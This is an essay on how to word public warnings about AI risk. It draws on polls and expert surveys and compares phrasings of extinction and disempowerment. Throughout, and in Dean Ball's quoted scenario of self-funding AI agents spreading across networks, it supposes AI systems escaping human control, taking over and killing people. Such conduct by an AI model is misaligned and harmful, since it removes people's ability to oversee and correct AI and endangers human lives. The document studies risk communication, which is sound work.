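YouGov has asked a similar question over several years. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern rose sharply among liberals but not among conservatives during three years of warnings and rapid progress in AI. In another September poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov,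 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). If this trend continues, the danger could become a party issue, and people might then judge a warning by who else believes it.

Thinking that AI is likely to cause extinction doesn't seem to make people treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as one of their two top issues, and about 2% thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 of 27) named AI, compared with 6% of all voters.

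This may be because people think extinction is far off, doubt that their vote can prevent it, or say "likely" to a pollster without much conviction. Each reason would call for a different warning. Someone who thinks the danger is distant needs to hear about the pace of AI progress, while someone who feels powerless needs to hear about a bill they can support. A more forceful statement that everyone will die would address neither concern. The poll also came before the events of September, which may have changed some people's priorities.

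Even people who fear for human survival may not be thinking of an AI takeover. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative.

Most Americans want companies to develop AI more slowly. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In a Future of Life Institute poll a year earlier, 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. Support for a halt may have looked weaker in 2026 because people could choose a milder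 option. Campaigners for a ban can't assume that everyone who fears extinction supports one.

In the same poll, 53% of people said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had changed little since March. Coxon's warning doesn't seem to have changed how people expect AI to affect their own lives, whatever effect it had on their fears for humanity.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

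None of this research settles whether it is better to warn of extinction or of disempowerment. That would take an experiment in which the warnings differed only in the outcome, and nobody appears to have published one. Trippenbach and colleagues changed the whole theme, Engagious changed several parts of its script at once, and Kestin and Soares combined extinction and disempowerment in one question. Rethink Priorities said in 2023 that it was unclear how messages about "extinction" compared with messages about severe harm in general, and suggested that the more extreme outcome might be less believable.

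The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could write one short warning with three endings: AI would kill everyone, AI would permanently take power while many people survived, or AI would permanently take power and might kill everyone. They would keep the speaker, the odds and the proposed law the same. It would need far more people than a focus group or a lecture hall can provide. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, the usual rule of thumb is

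people needed for each version ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take only 64 people per version. But in other experiments, caveats and expert disagreement have often shifted opinions by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect that small would take about 1,600 people per version, or 4,800 for all three.

The researchers should also check what people understood. Someone who agrees that "we could lose control of AI" may mean that employers and governments will use AI in ways ordinary people can't influence, which is a real worry but a different one. If readers of the second ending understood it that way, a high score for the message would only show that they agreed with something the speaker hadn't said.

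Finally, the experiment should count actions as well as opinions. Clicks on online adverts are one cheap measure. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, which campaigns against superintelligence, reports that 5% of the general public, and up to 11% of some audiences, clicked on its best adverts. But the group published these figures on a page that asks for donations, and a click takes almost no effort. Researchers could instead offer every participant the same letter to their representative and count how many people sent it after reading each ending.

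## How to word outcomes short of extinction

Until someone runs that experiment, speakers have to work out how listeners will understand a warning about losing control. Surveys of AI researchers offer some help, because AI Impacts has worded its questions about the worst outcomes in several ways and got different answers. Press coverage of those answers also shows how easily journalists shorten a careful phrase.

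### One question, two outcomes

The main question about catastrophe in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had three versions, and each researcher saw only one (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time limit.

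| Cause named in the question | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because some researchers gave very high answers. Quoting the mean instead of the median can therefore make researchers sound two or three times as worried.

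The last row is odd, because it describes a narrower event than the first. If people cause a catastrophe by failing to control an advanced AI, then advances in AI have also caused it, so

P(catastrophe from failing to control AI) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances)

Yet the median was twice as high. No single researcher made this mistake, since each answered only one version. AI Impacts had found the same gap in 2022, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, suggested that the median might lie close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a few different respondents could move the median from one to the other. Naming a cause may also have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. If so, a speaker who explains how people could lose control of AI may raise listeners' estimates whether or not the explanation is good.

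AI Impacts also asked nearly all the researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers then divided 100% among the possible results for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. This assumption should, if anything, make a catastrophe more likely. Researchers may have given it a lower probability because this question also required them to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

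Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was worded, and were much lower when the question gave the odds of other unlikely events as examples. Wording probably affects AI researchers' answers less, since they know the subject and work with numbers. But a campaigner who quotes a poll should also quote the question.

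No version of the AI Impacts question separates extinction from disempowerment, so nobody can say how much of the 5% belongs to each. Pollsters could easily ask about them separately. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about the destruction of humanity and the loss of control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. So at least 10% must have thought AI was likely to escape human control but not that it was likely to destroy humanity. YouGov apparently didn't ask whether humans could ever regain control, so the 63% doesn't measure how many people expect permanent disempowerment.

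### Did the researchers know what they were predicting?

Some of the people AI Impacts contacted disliked the survey questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered them and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey invited speculation about extinction without making clear how it would happen, or what the imagined AI could do and when. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, partly because some required researchers to assume that someone would build machines better than people at every task.

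Dietterich's objection applies to the question about good and bad results, but not to the three questions in the table, which don't include that assumption. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because a researcher could read "severe disempowerment" as a robot army seizing the world's capitals or as a slow loss of economic influence, and might give the two very different odds. AI Impacts tested its questions by asking people to think aloud as they answered. That should catch sentences people can't follow, but it may miss cases where people understand a sentence and still imagine different futures.

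Grace defends the survey by arguing that even rough guesses are informative. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey showed that this was wrong. That is a reasonable use of the results, whether the true figure is 5% or 10% and however it divides between the two outcomes. But the survey doesn't support quoting "5%" as the chance that everyone will die.

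AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. But Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 answers for comparison when he put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements, since they probably echo the training data, which includes published polls of experts. Someone who asks a chatbot for the odds of extinction may therefore get a figure that experts gave for extinction or disempowerment.

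### How "disempowerment" drops out

When AI Impacts released its results in January 2024, Scientific American reported that the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. They left out disempowerment. The press was only partly to blame, because Grace and colleagues had headed that part of their paper "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" The same omission occurs in writing for specialists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 14.4% mean as researchers' estimate of "extinction risk", although it soon notes that definitions of "doom" vary.

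"Extinction" is shorter and easier to understand than "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," so if a speaker joins the two with "or," other people will probably repeat only the first. Giving each outcome its own sentence and its own odds is probably safer, because a journalist who quotes only one of them will still quote a complete claim.

Headlines can be unclear about the odds as well as the outcome. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) combines a probability with "could". Read literally, this might mean a 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which is much less alarming than a 10% chance that it does so. Hubinger, the researcher, meant the chance of extinction itself. Giving a number already expresses doubt, so "a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" is clearer.

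Odds also need a time limit and any conditions the speaker has in mind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without saying by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and he might give a much lower figure for a world that regulates AI. The three researchers answered different questions, but a newspaper could easily hide that by printing only the percentages.

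### Phrases people have proposed

People in online forums who fear an AI takeover have looked for a phrase to replace "AI kills everyone", but their suggestions all have problems. One person thought the new phrase had to convey an outcome about as bad as everyone dying, without claiming that nobody would survive.

"AIs totally disempower humanity" comes closest to the technical term, but the person who suggested it worried that people would answer that capitalism or society already disempowers them. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups support that worry. A speaker could answer this objection by describing what would be new. People can now vote out a government or organise a strike, and sometimes they win, but after an AI takeover nothing they did could ever return them to power.

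Another suggestion was to say that AIs would "kill high fractions of humanity, including their children". Even a supporter found this clunky, but a more serious fault is that it leaves out the loss of control. A listener would probably think of something like a terrible plague, after which the survivors bury the dead and rebuild. "High fractions" is also vague, since it could mean a third of humanity or 99% of it.

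Two phrases were aimed at officials in Washington. Saying that AI could "overthrow the US government" presents an unfamiliar danger as one that national security staff already work to prevent. But it understates the danger, because it suggests that other countries would be safe, and because people have often overthrown governments without humanity losing control. "A national security emergency" is vaguer, since it could as easily mean a war with China.

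The person who favoured these two phrases knew about the problems. They recommended the phrases weakly and accepted that the speaker would then have to explain how advanced AI could lead to a takeover and many deaths. They added, fairly, that "kills literally everyone" needs just as much explaining, because it leaves out why an AI would do that.

The claim that most policymakers care little whether 99% or 100% of people die is plausible, but it compares two outcomes in which nearly everyone dies. It doesn't show that officials would react the same way to a takeover that left most people alive, or to an unspecified emergency.

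A survey of national security practitioners and policymakers suggests that "control" needs explaining to them too. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and that a sizable minority feared we would lose control of it with very harmful consequences. Some respondents apparently expect AI to run without human control and don't consider that a disaster. They might be thinking of a drone that chooses its own targets but that its owners could still ground the next day.

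Greenblatt proposed a full sentence instead of a phrase. He would say that a takeover would end human control over the future and would have "a high probability of killing billions", so people should try hard to prevent one. This is the most accurate of the proposals because it presents the loss of control as certain, which follows from the meaning of "takeover", and presents the deaths, which are in dispute, as highly probable.

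The sentence still leaves out how likely a takeover is, so a listener could agree with all of it and think the danger remote. Readers will probably take "high probability" to mean something closer to 50% than the speaker intends, as they do with the IPCC's terms, so a number beside the words would help. "Billions" also obscures the possibility that everyone dies. Greenblatt offered another version that compares an AI takeover to one by hostile aliens whose values we might not recognise. The comparison makes it easier to see why survivors would be badly off, but it also makes the warning easier to dismiss as science fiction.

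### What public statements have said since 2025

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* lists outcomes from economic obsolescence to extinction but gives no odds. Tens of thousands of people with different fears could therefore sign it without agreeing on which outcome was most likely, but readers can't tell from it which outcome any signatory expects, or whether extinction is a leading worry or a remote one.

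*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The statement, which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, doesn't mention extinction or deaths. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

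That wording suits the request. People can want the option of slowing down without believing that AI could cause extinction, and over a thousand people could sign without agreeing on how bad the worst case would be. But the statement describes how things could go wrong, not what the consequences would be. One reader might imagine software full of bugs that nobody can trace, and another might imagine the end of human government. If some signatories fear that everyone will die, the public can't learn that from the statement.

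Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was more vivid in a personal essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until they resemble "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies". This gives people something to picture without predicting any deaths. Ball also called "a genuine loss of control event" entirely possible if we do not act. But an "event" sounds like something that ends, as an oil spill does. Christiano, quoted by Chivers, avoided that implication by calling the loss of control "irreversible".

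Official wording in 2026 has been more cautious, but people can quote it selectively. Axios summarised the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s judgement of today's systems. Someone who repeats only that judgement could reassure the public about systems that don't exist yet.

In a response published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* expected that humanity "could be completely disempowered and go extinct", either quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually. The researcher thought this "could be more likely than not". Few short warnings both describe two routes and acknowledge that the result isn't guaranteed, as this one does. But because "and" joins the two outcomes, readers can't tell how likely the researcher thinks it is that people lose power but survive. In the next sentence, the researcher calls for making the risk of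 extinction the overriding priority and doesn't mention disempowerment.

Forecasters have described a loss of power more precisely than any of these statements do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040. That is a different danger, because people would still be in charge, but anyone could check in 2040 whether it had happened. A campaigner who fears an AI takeover could be similarly specific by saying, for instance, that AI systems would command the armed forces and that no government would be able to switch them off.

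### Four warnings from the same figures

Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover. If one happens, the speaker thinks there is a 25% chance that it kills everyone, and expects it to kill half of humanity on average. The 20% is only for illustration, and the other two figures are close to Greenblatt's 2025 estimates. Then

chance of extinction = 20% × 25% = 5%

chance of a takeover with survivors = 20% × 75% = 15%

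expected deaths = 20% × 50% = 10% of humanity

The speaker could turn these figures into very different warnings.

| Kind of warning | Wording |
|---|---|
| Flat | AI is going to take over and kill everyone. |
| Hedged in words | AI could take control from humanity, and many people might die. |
| Numerical | There is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone. |
| Range with a headline | AI could take control from humanity for good. I think there is about a 20% chance of that. It includes a 5% chance that everyone dies and a 15% chance that many of us survive but never regain control. These are my own guesses, and other experts' guesses are much higher or much lower. |

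Nobody has tested these four warnings. The judgements that follow are reasoning about how a listener might go wrong, not experimental results.

Someone who hears the flat warning will think the speaker is nearly sure of extinction, when the speaker puts the chance at 5%. The listener may also conclude that nothing can be done, because the warning states no condition. Adding one, as in "If AI takes over, everyone will die", fixes the second problem but still overstates the risk, since on these figures there is a 75% chance that people would survive a takeover.

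The hedged warning would be true whether the chance of a takeover were 1% or 90%, so listeners will come away with different estimates of the risk. Many will also think the speaker has ruled out extinction, since "many people might die" implies that others will live. Because "take control" doesn't sound permanent, they may expect humanity to win control back. Of the four warnings, this is the hardest to prove wrong and probably the least useful to someone deciding what to do.

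A listener who hears the numerical warning could easily assume that people stay in charge in the other 95% of futures, though the speaker expects a takeover with survivors in 15% of all futures. The warning leaves out three-quarters of the takeovers the speaker fears. Giving the expected deaths instead would cause a different confusion. "I expect AI to kill 10% of humanity" sounds like a forecast of 800 million deaths, but the speaker thinks there is an 80% chance of no takeover, and half of the 10% comes from the 5% chance that everyone dies.

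The range does best on these figures, but it has faults too. Some listeners will add 20%, 5% and 15% and get 40%, despite the word "includes". Others will miss that people also die in the futures with survivors. Those futures contribute half of the expected deaths, so a takeover with survivors kills about a third of people on average (5% / 15%). The speaker could add this, but each extra figure makes the warning harder to remember. Counting futures might be easier to follow: "Out of 100 futures, I expect AI to take over in 20. In five of those, everybody dies. In the other 15, about a third of people die on average, and the rest never get control back."

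Few people will repeat a warning that long in full, so the first sentence matters most. If a journalist quotes only "AI could take control from humanity for good", readers don't learn the odds or that people could die, but the quote is still true and covers every takeover the speaker fears. If the speaker had opened with the 5% chance of extinction and the journalist had quoted only that, readers would have learned about only a quarter of the danger.

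A speaker with different estimates should open with a different sentence. Suppose someone also puts the chance of a takeover at 20%, but thinks that 95% of takeovers would kill everyone. That gives a 19% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a takeover with survivors. This speaker can accurately say, "There is about a one-in-five chance that AI will kill everyone." Adding a sentence about survivors would make survival sound likelier than the speaker thinks it is.
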